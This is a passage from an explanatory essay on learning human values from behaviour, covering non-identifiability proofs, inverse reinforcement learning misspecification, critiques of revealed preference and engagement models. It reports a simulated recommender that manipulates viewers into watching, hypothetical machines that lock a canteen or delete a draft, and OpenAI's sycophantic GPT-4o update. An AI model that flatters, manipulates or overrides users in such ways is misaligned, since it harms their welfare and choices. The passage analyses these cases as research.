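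Her beliefs matter as much as her real options. If the street was open but she thought it was closed, the right answer is again 0.81. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. They also describe a study that used professional tennis players' serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. This was possible only because the researchers took the players' reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it.

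Lastly, the program needs a rule that connects what she wants with what she does. Two versions of that rule gave values of 1.50 and 2.20 for the park, and each version needs a value for $\beta$. In the maximum-entropy version, a reliable walker with $\beta = 3$ who thinks the park is worth 0.5 takes the same walks as an erratic one with $\beta = 0.5$ who thinks it is worth 3. All of these rules assume that she tends to walk towards what she likes.

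## Why choices do not determine values without further assumptions

If a program doesn't start with the assumption that people tend to move towards what they like, it has to work out from behaviour alone both what someone wants and how good they are at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine both. Their result is the best support for premise 2 of the sceptic's argument, that inferring values from choices requires assumptions that can't be inferred from the choices themselves.

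### Planners, rewards and a slice of cake

A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns what someone wants into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann write it as a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$. The planner includes all of a person's good sense, biases and bad habits. A planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$, meaning that someone who had the wants in $R$ and pursued them according to $p$ would behave exactly as that person does.

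Suppose an observer knows a person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never come up, so further observation would add no information. Even then, every reward function is compatible with every policy, given the right planner. For any policy $\pi$, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$ for every $R$.

For example, the magazine's accountant eats in a canteen that offers cake or salad, and he always takes the cake. Here are three explanations.

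| Who he might be | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational cake-lover | +1 | −1 | Picks the highest reward |
| A perfectly irrational cake-hater | −1 | +1 | Picks the lowest reward |
| An indifferent creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards |

Charging for cake would not distinguish the cake-hater from the cake-lover. The cake-hater's rewards are the cake-lover's with every sign flipped, so losing €10 pleases him exactly as much as it annoys the cake-lover. Since he always picks what he wants least, he buys cake at exactly the same prices as the cake-lover. The creature of habit also makes the same choices, because its habits cover every price.

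Changing the environment resolves most of the ambiguities that affect rational choosers, but it doesn't help here. The diversion near the editor's home showed which program was wrong about the school only because both assumed she was heading for what she liked.

The same problem appears if the observer thinks in probabilities. To judge a reward function, the observer needs to know how likely the accountant's policy would be if he had it:

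$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

The last factor is how common each planner is, which the observer must assume before seeing any behaviour. Most of us think that perfectly irrational people who hate cake are extremely rare. We are surely right, but we didn't learn this from the accountant's lunches, and we couldn't have learned it from other people's lunches either, because the same three explanations fit those too.

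### What a wrong guess can cost

Regret is the difference between the reward someone could have had and the reward they got. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about regret from Everitt and colleagues. Whatever a machine does for a person whose reward function it doesn't know, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

Suppose a machine orders the accountant's lunch. If it orders cake and he is the cake-hater, he gets −1 instead of +1, a regret of 2, which is the largest possible. Ordering salad for the cake-lover has the same regret. If the machine tosses a coin, the expected reward is 0 for either man, so the expected regret is 1, half the maximum. No other way of ordering has a lower worst-case expected regret.

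The theorem identifies what the machine cannot rule out. It does not give the probability of the bad outcome, which nobody could calculate without an assumption about how common the different planners are.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they fit a theory to data, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. They usually prefer the simplest theory that fits. One might hope that the same preference would rule out the cake-hater, who seems contrived.

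Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A complete human policy would need a very long program. Running the planner from any compatible planner-reward pair on its reward function generates the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.

Unfortunately, it takes only a few extra lines of code to turn the policy into pairs that explain nothing:

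- The creature of habit has the policy as his planner and a reward of zero for everything.
- A man who loves being himself gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. His planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- His opposite gets −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and his planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

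Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. They are all within a few lines of the shortest possible program, so a preference for short programs gives almost no reason to reject them. It also gives little reason to reject a version of the correct pair with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, but a machine that pursued the new reward function would do the opposite of what the accountant wants.

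Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If we also count a program's running time, the explanation that a person acts purely from habit still scores well, because its planner never computes any rewards. (The other two explanations score well only if the planner has access to the reward function's code.) Preferring a simple reward function also favours the habit explanation, in which the reward is always zero, while preferring a simple planner favours the explanation that the person values acting exactly as he does.

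### Proofs and a conjecture

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy, given the right planner | Proved |
| Some reward function makes any machine's regret at least half the maximum | Proved by Everitt and colleagues |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| Reversing both planner and reward adds almost no complexity | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
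| The pair people would recognize as right is much more complex than the simplest | Conjecture |

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which "0" stands for the correct description of the accountant and everything else takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a reasonable one, in which a few basic operations, such as running a planner or flipping a sign, have short programs, though how short they must be is a matter of intuition.

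Even a small difference in length can have a large effect. In the standard version of the simplicity rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, so a cake-hater who takes ten more bits to describe starts out about a thousand times less likely than the cake-lover. But which of them is shorter depends on the language. If it has a built-in command for finding the smallest number in a list and none for finding the largest, "picks the lowest reward" becomes the shorter description, and the cake-hater starts out more likely. Whoever chose the language would therefore have decided which explanation to favour without using any evidence about the accountant.

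The conjecture has weaker support. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a correct description of a person would have to include an enormous amount of detail about their mistakes. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree about what is irrational. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, thinkers have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values for thousands of years and haven't found one.

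The conjecture is that the right description is more complicated than the simplest alternative, but these arguments show only that it is complicated. The policy is complicated too, since it comes from a human brain in a messy world. If the accountant's brain contains something like wants and a method of pursuing them, describing those could be the shortest way of describing what he does. Physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, and few people conclude that simplicity is no guide in physics. The conjecture may well be true, but the reversal doesn't depend on it, because even if the right description were the shortest, its opposite would be nearly as short.

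### The choice method needs labels

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. (They compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive "ought" from "is" alone.)

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, express the gap as missing information:

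$$H(R, p) > H(\pi)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the three explanations of the accountant's lunch are equally likely, someone who knows everything about his behaviour still lacks $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information about which one is correct. Observing more lunches can't remove that uncertainty, but one reliable report that he enjoys cake can.

Gorman and Armstrong therefore say that value learning "must be at least semi-supervised, with labeled data points being normative assumptions". Semi-supervised learning combines a lot of unlabelled data with a few labelled examples. One of their example labels is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this isn't a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than preferences based on taste. Programmers may add such labels without noticing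 when they correct what look like obvious errors.

Learning values from observed choices therefore also requires human judgment, which labels can supply. These labels are often of a different kind. The editor's scores were judgments about photographs, whereas labels for the archive would be facts about her choices, such as that she ran the mayor's portrait as a favour, or that she picked the blurry photograph of the bridge at two in the morning and regretted it. A normative assumption doesn't have to come from labels, however. A programmer who writes the formula for a noisily rational chooser into the software has assumed that people tend to choose what they like. The theorem requires only that the assumption come from somewhere other than the behaviour, and semi-supervised learning is one way to supply it.

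### A recommender that knows its viewers

Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a machine that understands behaviour perfectly and serves people badly. Each day a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a viewer. Five numbers describe how well a video fits the viewer's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five describe how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, fit the viewer's weaknesses. If $\Delta_R$ is the mismatch with the preferences and $\Delta_p$ the mismatch with the weaknesses, the viewer watches to the end with probability

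$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

Only preferences count towards enjoyment. Watching is worth $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ to the viewer, and doing something else is worth 0.

Suppose one video has $\Delta_R^2 = 0.13$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.13$. The viewer finishes it 77% of the time and loses 3 points by finishing. Another has $\Delta_R^2 = 0.03$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.75$, so it suits the viewer's taste but has few hooks. The viewer finishes it 46% of the time and gains 7 points. A recommender designed to get videos watched will offer the first.

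That is roughly what happened with 150 simulated viewers. A system that knew everything about the viewers and tried to get them to watch its videos succeeded about 77% of the time, but left them worse off, with an average reward of about −2.4. An aligned system, which always picked the video the viewer would most enjoy, got its videos watched only about 46% of the time but left viewers better off, with an average reward of about +3. When systems that tried to get videos watched started with less knowledge, their average reward moved towards −2.4 as they learned.

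The size of the harm depends on numbers that Gorman and Armstrong chose. If watching were worth $10 - 20\Delta_R^2$, the first of the two videos would give the viewer about 5.7 points per offer and the second about 4.3, and the manipulative system would be the better one. The simulation doesn't measure how much damage real recommenders do, but it shows that what people watch can differ greatly from what they want. An observer who treated viewing as revealed preference would have judged the 77% system a great success.

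Gorman and Armstrong describe a field experiment on a recommender system in which people sometimes clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system that treated clicks as a sign of satisfaction would have made the site more frustrating.

"The Dangers in Algorithms Learning Humans' Values and Irrationalities" concludes that it is more dangerous for a machine to know people's irrationalities than their values, so it should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour. But of the recommendation systems the paper models, the all-knowing one and the aligned one both knew what their viewers liked, and they differed mainly in what they were trying to achieve.

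### Small errors in the assumed planner

Programs in practical use assume a planner, usually a noisily rational one, and the assumption is always somewhat wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A program that assumes noisy rationality can't determine whether he underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A program that assumes he overvalues short-term pleasure might infer that he enjoys writing all night, and could then delete his draft so that he can write it again.

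*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats some error in the planner as unavoidable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a mostly accurate planner may not give mostly accurate rewards. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. A program that is even slightly wrong about how steeply a person discounts the future, or about where the person's actions lead, can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

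In the example of the editor's walks, suppose the program assumes that she counts a reward one step away at 95% of its value. It could credit her with 95 points for going to the school and take away 100 when she leaves one step later. At that rate, the points cancel, because $95 - 0.95 \times 100 = 0$, so they don't affect the walks the program predicts. If her real rate is 90%, they add up to $95 - 0.9 \times 100 = 5$, and a machine that used these points to plan for her at that rate would send her to the school for no reason. Larger numbers would have the same effect even if the two rates were closer.

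These are worst cases. A program designed to prefer small rewards wouldn't produce a 100-point penalty, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates in a way like this might help, provided the true reward function is still among them. Some errors are also harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows that in a noisily rational model, any error in $\beta$, the chooser's reliability, only scales all the rewards by the same factor.

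Another of their theorems covers small errors in the observed behaviour. Someone who takes cake 50.1% of the time is nearly indistinguishable from someone who takes it 49.9% of the time, but a noisily rational model assigns them opposite tastes. In this case a mistake does little harm, because neither person has a strong preference about cake.

Skalse and Abate also showed that a noisily rational model is safe exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for someone with slightly different rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind and shows that the learned reward ends up close to the true one and carries over to new environments, though with an error that no number of demonstrations can remove. This result helps with people whose mistakes resemble small changes in taste. It doesn't help with an accountant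 who badly wants to eat salad and never manages to, because he behaves like someone with the opposite taste.

### People read each other successfully

The accountant's colleagues can easily tell that he likes cake, so the theorem might seem to rule out inferences that people actually make.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too. People succeed at inferring each other's values, and usually agree with each other, because they share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a 2009 proposal that people understand each other by inverting a model of rational action. On that account, the colleagues do what an inverse reinforcement learning program does and rely on the same kind of assumption.

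This reply shows that the problem is solvable in practice, and Armstrong himself warns in *Learning human preferences* (2020) against reading the theorem as a proof that we can't really know anything. But the assumptions still come from people, now from human psychology instead of from a programmer. A machine would still have to acquire them, and Armstrong thinks that in the worst case our way of understanding each other is so tangled up with the rest of the brain that a machine couldn't isolate it without already understanding people.

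A machine might be able to infer a person's values by examining their internal reasoning instead of their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob is betting with great confidence. If Alice wants money, she calls because she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she is attracted to Bob and hopes to flatter him by losing, she calls because his manner suggests that he has the better hand. Her choice is the same in both cases, but her calculations differ, so someone who could read her mental "code" could tell the cases apart.

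This escapes the theorem, which concerns only behaviour. But it works only if the observer knows that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. Brains don't come with labelled variables, so someone has to decide which activity in Alice's brain counts as wanting and which as calculating.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn how a demonstrator plans instead of assuming it. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving through small mazes with rewards on seven squares. Some were rational, some were short-sighted or gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident. Half of the twelve also acted partly at random. The researchers trained a neural network to infer each demonstrator's planning method and rewards. They then computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured how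 much of the possible true reward that plan collected.

| What the network started with | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Demonstrators are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Demonstrators are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Biases learned from tasks where the rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Biases learned by adjusting a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Biases learned with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

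The network in the last row still assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in every maze, but the rewards it inferred were nearly useless. Yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. In new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of a rational demonstrator's moves, while the networks that had help all scored below 64%. It had found a planner and a reward function that together produced the right moves, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows, but the reward function wasn't the demonstrator's.

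Both successful versions relied on a normative assumption. One started from a rational planner, which assumes that people are nearly rational. The other used tasks with known rewards, which means that someone has labelled those tasks with what the demonstrator wants. Learning the biases therefore reduces how much people have to specify, but they still have to supply the assumption that makes the learning possible.

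Shah and colleagues thought the gains from learning biases were smaller than the losses from using a neural network to plan. With a rational demonstrator, an exact planner that assumed rationality recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the two learned planners recovered about 87% and 86%. But with a noisily rational demonstrator, the exact planner recovered only 8.7%, against 91.4% for the learned planner that had seen known rewards. The exact planner averaged 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, so learning the bias was worthwhile if some demonstrators might be erratic. However, all the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may not use the same planner for different tasks.

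Shah and the podcast host Daniel Filan discussed how researchers could get known rewards for real people, and Filan pointed to a method from economics. Researchers can pay people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximizes expected utility. This fixes the scale of the rewards, but it assumes that people want the tickets and that they handle probabilities rationally. Researchers were supposed to learn from the planner how people handle probabilities.

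### Do weak assumptions suffice?

The assumptions needed to infer values from choices may be so weak that nobody would dispute them. Suppose an accountant chooses cake over one alternative twenty days in a row. If he is even slightly more likely to take what he prefers, he doesn't hate cake. If indifferent people choose at random, he isn't an indifferent person choosing cake out of habit either, because the chance of such a person choosing it every time is about one in a million. Researchers are also finding ways to assume less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with someone who is still learning how to get what they want. It requires less than noisy rationality and drops the assumption, common in earlier work, that a person's policy never changes.

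Weak assumptions are good for excluding absurd explanations of a person's choices, but much less useful for deciding between plausible ones. An accountant who eats cake every day may love cake, or he may want to lose weight and give in each time. Both explanations fit the assumptions that he is somewhat rational and usually gets something he likes.

Shah used a similar example in his conversation with Filan. A person who eats cake might care about their health but have a bias towards short-term pleasure. Filan objected that people can care about living long and still eat some cake, and that a machine would also observe them putting on a seat belt. Shah answered that a program which assumed perfect rationality would infer that they don't want to die in a crash but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. Such a program can always explain a lapse as a preference by adding enough detail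 to the reward function.

Wrongly treating a choice as a mistake is also dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person isn't fully rational, a machine that maximizes the person's rewards can increase them by taking the decision away from the person. For example, a machine that was sure the accountant's choice of cake was a lapse might lock the canteen.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the accountant takes cake but approves when someone else orders salad for him, we can learn something about his biases from the difference. This only works when the biases in approving differ from the biases in acting. The approval is itself a label, and Martin expects that we would still need some labels to determine what counts as a bias.

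### Language models and human views of mistakes

Armstrong's 2020 post considers another source of assumptions, the enormous amount that people have written about each other. In his optimistic scenario, a few labels would teach a machine roughly what preferences and biases are, and it could then use psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction as evidence about people. In the pessimistic scenario, the labels wouldn't be enough, and the machine would treat a psychology paper as one more piece of behaviour. It could predict that a psychologist would write the paper without learning anything from it about what people want.

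Language models have made the optimistic scenario look much more likely than it did in 2020. A current chatbot asked about the accountant will suggest habit, a sweet tooth or a failed diet far more readily than the idea that he hates cake and always does what he hates. It can also explain anchoring and call it a bias. Nobody had to write down a complete list of normative assumptions for it to do this, a list Gorman and Armstrong thought would be prohibitively complex.

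This is the best of the replies to the practical problem, but the sceptic is still right, because the model learned what counts as a mistake from text in which people had already identified mistakes. Developers then trained it further on people's judgments of its answers. The method now depends on the writing of millions of people rather than on a few labels chosen by a programmer. That makes any one person's prejudices matter less, but it doesn't help where people disagree, as they did in the studies of gambles and of American and Indian explanations.

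Armstrong warns that biases don't form a clear category. He thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. If someone pays more for the same chocolates in a prettier box, they may have misjudged the chocolates, or they may like pretty boxes. A language model can summarize what people tend to say about such purchases, but the buyer may never have decided whether the choice was a mistake or a preference.

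## Whether people have a value function to reveal

Premise 3 of the sceptic's argument is that people had a value function before anyone applied either method. Read strictly, it means each person has a single ranking of all the options, complete before anyone asks about it. If the buyer never decided whether the prettier box was worth the extra money, there is no answer for a program to find. The philosophers Amartya Sen and Daniel Hausman, who wrote two of the best-known criticisms of revealed preference, disagree about whether one ranking is enough. Experiments by psychologists and economists cast doubt on whether the ranking is ever complete.

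### The second-largest slice

Revealed preference theory can make premise 3 true by definition, because it treats whatever function fits a person's choices as that person's utility. Sen (1977) points out in *Rational Fools* that, under this definition, anyone who chooses consistently will seem to maximize their own utility, even "a raving altruist or a class conscious militant". Such a value function exists, but it may have little to do with how good the person thinks the options are.

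Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, had already argued that the approach assumes both too little and too much. It assumes too little because choices aren't the only evidence about what people want. It assumes too much because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one. (Economists aren't the only people who think this way. Sen recalls an English literature exam in Calcutta that told candidates to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, and then asked, "Whom would you choose?")

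Sen's standard example is a dinner guest. In Osmani's retelling in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, the guest leaves the last apple on the table so as not to look greedy, but would happily have taken one if there had been more. Similarly, suppose the magazine editor is at the publisher's house and wants as much cake as she can have without taking the largest slice.

| Evening | Slices on the plate | What she takes |
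|---|---|---|
| Friday | 80 g, 120 g | 80 g |
| Saturday | 80 g, 120 g, 160 g | 120 g |

On Friday she turned down 120 grams for 80, and on Saturday she turned down 80 for 120. This breaks the weak axiom, as her choices of cheese and olives did, and no utility function of weight alone can explain both choices. But she knew what she wanted and got it both times. A program given only her Saturday choices would infer that she likes a 120-gram slice best. It would then order her that size for an evening at home alone, when she would rather have 160.

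We could keep the value function by describing the options more fully, so that "120 grams, the largest on the plate" and "120 grams, not the largest" count as different things. But if a program could use any detail, including the date, she would never face the same options twice, and her choices could never be inconsistent. Someone has to specify that being the largest slice matters and the date doesn't. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, denies that examples like these are a problem for standard rational choice theory. But he agrees with Sen that an observer can't tell whether a chooser is being inconsistent without looking beyond her choices to her motives.

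Duty raises a harder problem than manners. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. Your concern is sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, so that stopping it makes you better off. It is commitment if you don't feel any worse but think the torture is wrong and are ready to act.

Sen also tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this was unfair. When asked which he would have taken, he says the small one, and the second boy can't see why he is complaining, since that's the one he got. The first boy would have chosen the small apple even though he wanted the large one, so a program that learned from his choices would keep giving him small apples.

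Sen concluded that economists expect too much of a single preference ranking. He writes that it is supposed to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarize their idea of what should be done and describe what they do. He adds that someone who had no use for the distinctions between these four things "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

### Romeo's mistake

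Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo would much rather live with Juliet than die, but he kills himself because he thinks she is dead. She is alive, and he could have been with her if he had waited, so a theorist who defines preference by choice has to say that he preferred death to life with Juliet. If we know what he believed, his choice shows only that he preferred death to life without her.

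When the editor wrongly thought a street was closed, a false assumption about her beliefs led only to a wrong estimate. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that preference can't even be defined by choice, and recommended abandoning the notion of revealed preference altogether. He thought game theory showed the problem most vividly. A footballer taking a penalty would rather shoot left while the keeper dives right than have both go left. Game theorists need that preference to analyse the penalty, but the footballer never gets to choose between the two outcomes because the keeper decides which way to dive.

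In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable", but his own account supports premise 3. He thinks a preference is a total comparative evaluation, meaning that the person has compared the options by everything that matters to them, including duty and manners. On this account, the editor at dinner prefers a smaller slice to looking greedy. People have a ranking in their heads, and an observer who knows their beliefs can learn about it from their choices.

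Hausman's single ranking would be enough to predict what the editor does, but it may not match what is good for her, because she may knowingly put someone else first. Even if a program recovered the ranking perfectly, it would still be unclear whether the program should serve her ranking or her welfare, which was Sen's worry.

### Options that nobody has ranked

People's preferences may also not be "total". According to Osmani, Sen accepted that some pairs of options stay unranked however carefully a person thinks about them. Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you would be at severe risk of poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom.

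Suppose someone can't say that either is better. It's tempting to call the two options equal, but then a tiny improvement to one of them would settle the matter. If $u(\text{stay}) = u(\text{go})$, and moving with an extra €100 is better than moving without it, then

$$u(\text{go} + €100) > u(\text{go}) = u(\text{stay})$$

and they should pack their bags. Most people in this position would be as torn as before, so no set of single numbers describes their view. A Bradley–Terry model has to use single numbers. If half of the people with this dilemma stayed and half went, the model would give the two lives equal scores and treat the €100 as a reason to go.

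Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites experiments from 2019 in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference can't account for. Li connects such results to older research on the gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. This gap can arise because people are uncertain, because they are trading one value against another, or because their circumstances prevent them from acting as they would like. Someone who trains a model on a large dataset of preferences usually can't tell which of these causes applied to a particular person.

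### Cheap bets and expensive keyboards

If people had a finished ranking of their options, their answers shouldn't depend on how a researcher asked. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between two bets and, separately, put a price on each. One bet in every pair offered a good chance of a small win, and the other a small chance of a large one. Of 173 participants, 127 contradicted themselves every time they had chosen the safer bet, by putting a higher price on the riskier one.

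The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments were at fault. In 1979 they ran their own, with real money at stake for some of the participants. One of their pairs was as follows.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 35 in 36, for $4 | 1 in 36, for $1 | $3.86 |
| Riskier | 11 in 36, for $16 | 25 in 36, for $1.50 | $3.85 |

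Even when the answers affected what people earned, about 70% of those who chose the safer bet priced the riskier one higher. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but says it is worth $4 to her and the riskier one $6. Her choice and her prices rank the bets in opposite orders, and it's hard to say which answer is the mistake. The usual explanation is that a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar prizes, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning.

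The editor faces the same two kinds of question when she scores photographs and compares them in pairs. If scoring draws her attention to technical quality and comparing draws it to which picture is more striking, she could score the bridge above the heron but choose the heron when she compares the two. Comparisons may be more consistent than scores, but that doesn't show that they are closer to what she really thinks.

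Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec ran the experiment with social security numbers that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, and reported it in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their own social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. The fifth of the class with the lowest numbers would pay about $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the highest would pay about $56. For a rare wine, the averages were about $12 and $38.

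Still, nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines above the other. The number seems to have set the general level of a student's prices, and the student then kept those prices in a sensible order. Anyone who saw only one student's answers would have thought they came from settled preferences.

In other experiments, the three researchers played people unpleasant noises and asked how much they would have to be paid to hear them again. The first price mentioned affected the answers, and the effect didn't fade as people heard more of the noise. Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very little anchoring for ordinary goods, so the size of the effect is in doubt. Preference reversals are better established, and they alone show that some of what researchers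 record depends on the question.

### The inner rational agent

Many economists treat such findings as errors to correct. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with full information, complete attention and sound reasoning, and count that as the person's real preference. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this preference purification in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent stuck inside a faulty psychological shell, and that there is no good reason to believe this agent exists.

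Suppose the magazine's accountant takes whichever of cake and salad the canteen puts at eye level. An economist who wants to purify his choice has to ask what he would take if the display made no difference to him. We can tell him what is in the cake and correct his arithmetic, but good reasoning doesn't tell anyone how much they want cake. If the sight of cake makes him want it, it would also make a flawless reasoner with the same appetite want it. The economist assumes that the accountant has a ranking of cake and salad that doesn't depend on the display, but he may not have one.

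Defenders of correcting choices have a good answer when the mistake is one of fact. Romeo would have wanted someone to stop him, and we don't need a theory of his inner self to know it. Or take a gambler who bets on tails because a coin has just landed heads five times. If he says that tails is due, he is wrong about the coin, and he might well thank us for telling him. (If he just enjoys betting on a change of luck, he hasn't made a mistake, so we do have to ask.)

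Another defence requires only a partial ranking. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that one option should count as better than another only if people choose it under all the conditions an economist considers relevant. If the accountant takes cake over liver wherever the canteen puts them, cake is better for him than liver. The method doesn't rank cake against salad. This is an honest way to correct for the influence of displays, but it doesn't restore the finished value function in premise 3, and a machine that orders lunch has to fill the gaps somehow.

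### Two selves and a feed

Engineers face the same difficulty when they train a system on what people do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a social media platform to a party host who sees that you have nearly finished the crisps and refills the bowl. You may have loved them, or you may have hoped someone would take them away. The platform they describe is run to make its users happy, not to make a profit, but it can measure only how long they stay.

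Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self wants the next item with probability $p$, whatever it is. The considered self gets a benefit $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and the chance that it still wants more after any given item is $q$. Each item also costs the user $W$, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. When the considered self has had enough, the user stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps wanting one more. The average length of a visit is

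$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the average net benefit to the considered self is

$$\frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The considered self decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the benefit would be negative.

Let $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, and suppose the platform makes its content gradually harder to stop looking at.

| Pull on the impulsive self ($p$) | Items per visit | Net benefit |
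|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Visits get longer until the user gets no net benefit from them, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only $p$, then whatever the other numbers are, the content that keeps people longest gives them a net benefit of zero. The platform could also have produced ten-item visits by offering content that stays interesting for longer. With $p = 0$ and $q = 0.9$, the length is again 10 but the net benefit is 10, so we can't use visit length to distinguish the best platform in this example from one that gives users no net benefit.

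Content can be both more tempting and more rewarding, so a stronger pull isn't always bad. Suppose $v$ rises from 2 by 0.8 times $p$. The net benefit is then highest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 6, and the content serves both selves better than dull content would. However, the platform can't tell when it has passed that point.

Gorman and Armstrong's recommender also kept people watching to their own detriment. This model adds a direct clue to how premise 3 works in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues write that one could say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the considered self's as the "actual" ones. The user has a value function in the model because of that choice. Most of us would agree with it when the impulse is to eat crisps, but it's less obviously right when the impulse is generous and the considered view is mean.

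### An update that people liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the old version the next day.

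OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, which measure such things as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs data probably made things worse, since users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter notice about the withdrawal, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

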